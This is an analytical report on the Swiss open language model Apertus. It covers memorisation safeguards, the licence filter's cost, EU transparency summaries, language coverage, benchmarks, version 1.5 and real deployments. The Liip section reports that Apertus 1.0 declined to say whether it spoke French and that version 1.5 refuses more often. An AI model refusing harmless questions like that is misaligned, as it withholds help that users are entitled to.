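The method failed for 22 of 10,672 planted passages, which the models reproduced with a score of at least 0.7. All 22 came from famous works, including the Bible, the US Constitution, Shakespeare's plays and Keats's poems. These works appear all over the web with different line breaks and spacing. One extra line break changes the 50-token window, so the software leaves out different tokens in each copy, and the model learns the tokens missing from one copy by training on another.

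Only 0.2% of the passages failed, and Shakespeare is in the public domain. But the test favoured the method, because the team planted identical copies. The copyrighted texts people copy most, such as song lyrics, circulate in many slightly different versions, as Keats's poems do. The protection is therefore weakest for popular works, whose owners have the most reason to sue. In a slide on Apertus 1.0, Schlag promises "no memorisation", which the 22 memorised passages disprove. In a later slide, he more accurately describes preventing memorisation as a practice.

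### The price of the licence filter

The clearest measured loss in performance comes from the licence checks on post-training data. The team took the 8B model after 10 trillion tokens and fine-tuned copies of it on filtered and unfiltered versions of Tulu 3, a public collection of instruction examples. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that filtering lowered the average score on 13 tests from 0.443 to 0.417, but these numbers are probably a copying error, because they are identical to the scores listed for BBQ, the bias test. Averaging the 13 published scores gives 0.466 without the filter and 0.435 with it. Either way, the relative drop is 6–7%.

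All of it comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that counts twice among the 13, once with a strict way of reading the model's answers and once with a looser one.

| Test | Without licence filter | With licence filter |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, strict reading | 0.513 | 0.253 |
| MMLU, looser reading | 0.538 | 0.391 |
| Average of the other 11 | 0.455 | 0.456 |

With four options per question, 0.253 is about what guessing would produce. The change in fine-tuning examples is unlikely to have erased half of the model's knowledge. The score fell much further under the strict reading, which suggests that the model often stopped giving its answer in the expected form. The released 8B model, fine-tuned on a later mixture that also passed the licence checks, scored 60.9% on MMLU. On six multilingual tests, the filter lowered scores by about 4%.

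The technical report presents the loss as necessary for responsible development, but on this evidence the loss was small and the team could recover much of it. However, the experiment did not include the opt-outs. The sites that block AI crawlers probably include many professional publishers, so losing their 8% of the English text may matter more than losing a typical 8%. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that doing without some data has "consequences on performance".

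### "No illegal data"

On the slide where Schlag promises no memorisation, he also promises "no illegal data". For the web text, this depends on the law letting developers use pages whose owners have not objected. EU law broadly does. For Swiss law, the technical report refers readers to an analysis by David Rosenthal and Livio Veraldi of the law firm Vischer. Both also advised the project, so an independent opinion would carry more weight.

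The compliance claim is harder to defend for the text that other AI models wrote. Neither Meta nor Alibaba has released the training data of the Llama and Qwen models that wrote and graded answers for post-training. The technical report cites an article about Meta and the pirate library LibGen to support its remark about illegal material in open-weight models. Nearly 300,000 of the fine-tuning examples also come from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

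An answer that Llama generated about something else is unlikely to contain much of any particular book, so the legal risk from this is probably small. But although the team checked the datasets' licences, it had no way to check what the models that generated them had been trained on, so an accurate claim would be "no data that we know to be illegal".

### Grading the public summaries

Article 53 also requires the public summary, and outsiders have compared Apertus with its competitors on this requirement. Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) noted that the AI Office had not explained how to judge whether a summary was good enough, so they developed a grading method with a colleague. The AI Accountability Lab uses it to give summaries two grades. According to the lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, the transparency grade concerns how a developer presents the information, and the usefulness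 grade concerns whether the information meets the needs of those affected.

Apertus 1.0 did very well, but version 1.5 did not at first. On 5 August 2026, three days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave that version's summary a C for transparency (54%) and a C+ for usefulness (61%). It was embarrassing for a project whose case depends on disclosure to declare that it used crawlers and then give no details of them. The section on crawlers scored 2% for transparency and zero for usefulness, while the section on public datasets got full marks.

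The AI Accountability Lab's overview page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now gives version 1.5 higher grades, B+ and A+. The Lab invites developers to report updated summaries for rescoring, so the project has probably filled the gap.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
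| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The grades are low mostly because the summaries are vague. In its summary for GPT-5.2, OpenAI describes data from unnamed partners as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts", which gives a publisher no useful information. The AI Accountability Lab complained in August that most developers name Common Crawl without saying which version they used, and that none lists the websites it crawls itself. The Apertus team publishes the names and versions of its main web collections, so a publisher can look for its own pages in them.

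A table in Schlag's May 2026 slides gives Apertus a tick for compliance with Article 53 and gives crosses to Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral, Llama, and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 series. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) supports some of the crosses, since it found no meaningful summaries for GPT-5 or Mistral's newest models in December 2025. But the Act gives models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, so GPT-4 and the Llama models were not yet late. OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek have all published summaries since Open Future's complaint, so the table is now out of date for them. It is up to the AI Office to decide whether these summaries, and Apertus's, are detailed enough.

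### Paying creators

The project does not pay the writers or owners of its web text, and Article 53 does not require it to. Some commercial developers buy licences from publishers. A fully open project would find that difficult even with a larger budget, because publishers that sell access to their archives usually don't want the buyer to make the text public.

The licence permits commercial use, so Swisscom and Amazon can earn money from a model built on unpaid work. This weakens the defence that Apertus is a public research project that gives its model away. The Goldfish loss protects writers from one kind of harm, since it makes Apertus unlikely to reproduce an article word for word. But the model can still answer, in its own words, the question that would have brought readers to the article, and for many publishers losing those readers is probably the greater harm.

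## Language coverage, test results and reception

Besides data compliance, the Apertus team's main claim is about languages. On the project's home page, *Open weights, open data, open science*, the Swiss AI Initiative advertises a model "trained on 1000+ languages". That is true of the training data, but a model can be trained on text in a language and still be unable to answer a question in it.

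### What "1,000 languages" means

The pretraining text contains 1,811 languages, all those in the FineWeb-2 web collection. Post-training covered 149 languages and the tests covered 94. Apertus can probably hold a decent conversation in fewer than that, perhaps a few dozen, because the amount of post-training data varied widely among the 149. Of the roughly four million fine-tuning examples that Hernández-Cano and colleagues list, 1.27 million come from a set of conversations in eight languages. Another 880,000 are questions and answers based on Wikipedia in many languages. The African languages have 7,339 examples in total.

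About 40% of Apertus's pretraining text is not in English, whereas Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* cites estimates of around 10% for current models. Judging by the dataset sizes, the share fell from about 41% in the first stage to about a third in the last two, as mathematics and code took up more of the mixture.

Within the non-English part, the team kept languages at roughly their natural frequency on the web, so a few big languages supply most of the text and hundreds of others supply very little. The team filtered for quality only in the 20 languages with the most text, where they kept the best third of pages and, for the last 3 trillion tokens, the best tenth. They did not filter the other languages for quality because the amount of text drops off quickly beyond those 20. To preserve the proportions, they kept a random third of the pages in the other languages,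 and later a random tenth. Languages with few pages online therefore lost most of them regardless of quality, although keeping every page in the smallest languages would have added very little text to the total.

Version 1.5 partly fixes this. The technical report *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a new filter that ranks pages in 100 languages, though the other languages still contribute only a 10% sample. But the text mixture is less multilingual than before. Non-English and translated material makes up a little under a third for most of the additional training and about a quarter at the end.

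Bosselut told Herzog (2025), in *Switzerland offers the world a Romansh-speaking AI model*, that Apertus can learn Romansh from little data because it has also learned Italian, which is similar. This kind of transfer has limits, even for much stronger models. More than 350 researchers wrote the questions for *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense in 141 language varieties. The leading models did well overall, but their accuracy on translations of the same questions differed by up to 68% between languages.

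Apertus's own results suggest a similar drop. On INCLUDE, a set of multiple-choice questions about regional knowledge in 44 languages, the 70B model got 58.2% right. On a newer set in 45 further languages it got 41.6%, where guessing would give about 25%. The newer set was hard for all the models compared, none of which reached 47%.

### Even costs across languages

A tokenizer splits text into tokens for a model to process, and it can need many more tokens for some languages than for others. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in Tibetan, a Tibetan speaker pays three times as much for a service that charges by the token, and can fit only a third as much text into the model's context window. The model also learns from only a third as many sentences in Tibetan as in English for the same number of training tokens.

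The Apertus team adapted the tokenizer of Mistral's Nemo model after comparing it with those of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 in 55 languages. They measured unfairness between languages with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. A value of zero would mean that every language needs the same number of tokens for the same content, and Mistral's tokenizer had the lowest value of the four. Gemma's produced about as few tokens but needed a vocabulary twice as large, which makes pretraining less efficient. The comparison leaves out more than 1,700 of the languages in the training data. Text in rare scripts probably needs the most tokens, since this type of tokenizer falls back on single bytes when its vocabulary contains no longer sequence that matches the text.

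### Romansh

Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, has about 60,000 speakers and six main written varieties: Rumantsch Grischun, the common standard, and the regional Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter and Vallader. A model that mixes them up writes Romansh that nobody uses. For post-training, the team put together 46,923 examples covering all six (a table in the technical report gives the total as 46,170). The examples include dictionary entries, sentences paired with German, French, Italian or English, and exercises in telling the varieties apart.

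The team then tested translation between German and each variety, first giving the models three example pairs. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. From Sursilvan into German, Apertus 70B scored 37.3 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 28.0. From German into Sursilvan, their scores were lower, at 15.2 and 11.9. For Sutsilvan, Apertus scored 27.9 and Llama 16.0 into German, and 8.2 and 6.6 from German.

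Apertus seems to understand Romansh fairly well but write it badly. BLEU scores for different target languages are not strictly comparable, but these differences are large. Apertus beat Llama in every comparison, though its lead was small in translation into Romansh, which a Romansh newspaper or school would need most. Llama was the only other model compared, and the benchmark was a preliminary version whose lead author, Jannis Vamvas, contributed to Apertus. For version 1.5, the team added 30,000 examples of translation from German into Romansh, presumably to improve the weaker direction.

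### Scores in September 2025

The first version's results depended heavily on the kind of test. The team first evaluated the base models, before post-training, on six tests of general language understanding, with tasks such as choosing a plausible ending for a passage or answering school science questions. The 70B model averaged 67.5, close to OLMo2 32B (67.7) and Llama 3.1 70B (67.3) and a little below Qwen2.5 72B (69.8). It also had the highest score of any model on XCOPA, a multilingual test of cause and effect.

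However, these averages don't separate models very well. Apertus 8B scored 65.8, less than two points below Apertus 70B, which is nearly nine times its size. The differences were much larger on factual knowledge, where Apertus 70B averaged 58.9, against 62.0 for OLMo2 32B, 66.7 for Llama and 72.5 for Qwen.

After post-training, Apertus was behind the open-weight models on most things that people use an assistant for.

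| Test (% correct) | Apertus 70B | OLMo2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible endings, 31 languages (HellaSwag) | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| General knowledge, 15 languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Regional knowledge, 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland, 5 languages (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
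| School mathematics, 11 languages (MGSM) | 64.3 | 67.3 | 86.0 | 76.2 |
| Harder mathematics (Hendrycks MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 47.0 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 75.2 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 86.3 |

Meta's model scored higher than Apertus on SwitzerlandQA, which is a little embarrassing because the Swiss team wrote the test themselves, partly in Romansh. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call Apertus "the leading fully open LLM today". That was fair for regional and cultural knowledge, but OLMo2 was better at mathematics and reasoning at less than half the size. SmolLM3, a fully open model with only 3 billion parameters, averaged 58.5 on the coding and mathematics tests, compared with 54.4 for Apertus 70B.

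The team attributes Apertus 1.0's weak results in mathematics and code to its lack of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which most of the other models had undergone. In this method, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The licence filter and the 70B model's low learning rate may also have contributed, but their effects are harder to measure.

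### "Unusable"

Swissinfo reports that within weeks of the launch, some early users were calling Apertus "unusable" and unable to answer even the most basic questions. Lavrovsky, the community lead, replies that the team designed Apertus as a foundation that companies, institutions and researchers can adapt to their own needs, not as a rival to ChatGPT. Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus*, from October 2025, also labels as false the claim that Apertus is Switzerland's ChatGPT.

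This reply is partly right, because ChatGPT combines a model with a lot of other software, while the Apertus team released a model without a chat window. People could try it on the website of Public AI, an American non-profit. But a company looking for a foundation can also download Llama or Qwen, and Apertus was behind those on the team's own tests, which compared the models alone. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, an AI company in Ticino that works extensively with Apertus, estimates that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models at launch, a gap he described to Swissinfo as "enormous" in this field.

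### Apertus 1.5 and Apertus Mini

Version 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, continues the training of the earlier models. Its most visible addition is the ability to process images and sound. A separate program divides a picture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and replaces each block with one of 131,072 codes, which the model processes as extra tokens. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, and a minute of audio becomes 2,400. The model is trained to take image tokens as input but not to generate them, so it cannot produce images. The large blocks reduce the computation each picture needs but blur small print, which Xu and colleagues think is the likely reason that Apertus does worse than other open models at reading text in images.

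The team also added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and an optional thinking mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers. In the team's experiments, training on worked reasoning raised mathematics scores by 7 to 18 points in thinking mode but lowered instruction-following scores by 12 to 14, mostly because about a quarter of the model's reasoning got stuck in repetition. The team therefore had a trial version of the 8B model attempt each problem eight times without thinking, and included worked reasoning in the training data only for problems it never solved. Other companies' models, including Kimi, Qwen and Gemma, generated much of this reasoning.

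According to Xu and colleagues, the new Apertus models beat the old ones on nearly every benchmark, and thinking mode improves the 8B model's mathematical reasoning scores by up to 20 points. They also found that the 8B model follows instructions better than every model they compared it with, including open-weight ones, and leads fully open models of its class on knowledge and cultural tests. The context window has grown fourfold to 262,144 tokens. Swiss AI notes on the download page that the model can't yet call outside tools in thinking mode, which limits its use in software agents.

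The team gave the 70B model half the additional training they had planned because they wanted the processors for the next Apertus, and the model is hardly better than the 8B on images and audio. The 8B's first run left out the better English web pages, the mathematics and the code, because the data was scattered across team members' personal directories and the launch scripts found only part of it. The team discarded that run and started again.

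Apertus Mini is a set of 16 compact models for phones and other small devices, which the EPFL AI Center presents as a companion to the main models. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) explains how the team made them. In distillation, a small model learns from the probabilities that a large one gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than the correct token alone. Quantization then stores the parameters as less precise numbers to save memory, and some further distillation recovers some of the lost quality. Full openness is a practical advantage in this last step, because anyone shrinking Apertus can use the original training data, while anyone shrinking Llama has to guess at a substitute.

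### Who uses it

By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person or program can download a model many times without using it. Lavrovsky's other figures are more informative. He knows of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred derived models, including the one from AI Singapore, which wanted a model whose training data it could inspect.

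The canton of Ticino is moving its automatic translation of administrative documents to Apertus. Its migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and is restricted in where it can send them. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy calls the office's needs "almost the perfect embodiment of the model's strengths". His company often prefers Apertus for translation between the national languages. "We're not doing charity," he told Swissinfo, though he also said that Apertus is still behind other open-weight models on tasks that require several independent steps. In Basel, the news site Bajour runs the model on local machines to prepare political news and search years of cantonal parliament transcripts.

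Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, is less convinced. Its chatbot ZüriCityGPT answers questions about the city and comes in two versions, one using Apertus and the other an OpenAI model. In both, search software finds relevant passages on the city's website, and the model writes an answer from them. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) reports automatic scores for answers given to real users.

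| Model | Answers scored | Good answers | Faithfulness to sources (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | 1,466 | 40% | 0.53 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 287 | 59% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,935 | 70% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 216 | 87% | 0.84 |

Liip cares most about faithfulness, the degree to which the sources support an answer, and it barely improved. Luna is the smallest model in its family, so the comparison doesn't show how Apertus performs against OpenAI's best models. The two systems also use different search software, and the Apertus version gets half as much source text. Asked for Zurich's population, the Apertus version gave an up-to-date number with the wrong date, after its search software had ranked statistics from 2010 to 2013 above the current page. Refusals can also lower the faithfulness score, since a refusal has no source to match, and Apertus 1.5 refuses more often. When Liip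 asked who the mayor was, version 1.0 confidently named the previous one, while version 1.5 replied that its sources did not contain the name. Version 1.5's reply was less helpful than Luna's correct answer but better than version 1.0's mistake.

Apertus 1.5 scored slightly lower than Luna on 25 real users' questions that Liip ran through both systems, averaging 4.92 out of 6 against Luna's 5.08. When Liip asked version 1.0 in French whether it spoke French, it declined to discuss its linguistic abilities, whereas version 1.5 answers yes, in French.

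Liip gives Apertus only half as much source text because, at the providers it compared, a token from Apertus 70B costs about four times as much as one from Luna. Running the model costs money even though the download is free, and a large company can spread its costs over far more customers than a Swiss host can. Liip would like a version with between 8 and 70 billion parameters. It had not used Apertus in any client project by September, and Josef Kruckenberg, who heads its generative AI projects, told Swissinfo it was too early to say how it might use version 1.5.

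The next full version, Apertus 2.0, is due in 2027, according to the official roadmap that Swissinfo cites. Public AI promises it "in months, not years" in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). If Magnolfi's estimate is right, Apertus 2.0 must make up about two years of other developers' progress, plus any further progress they make before its release.
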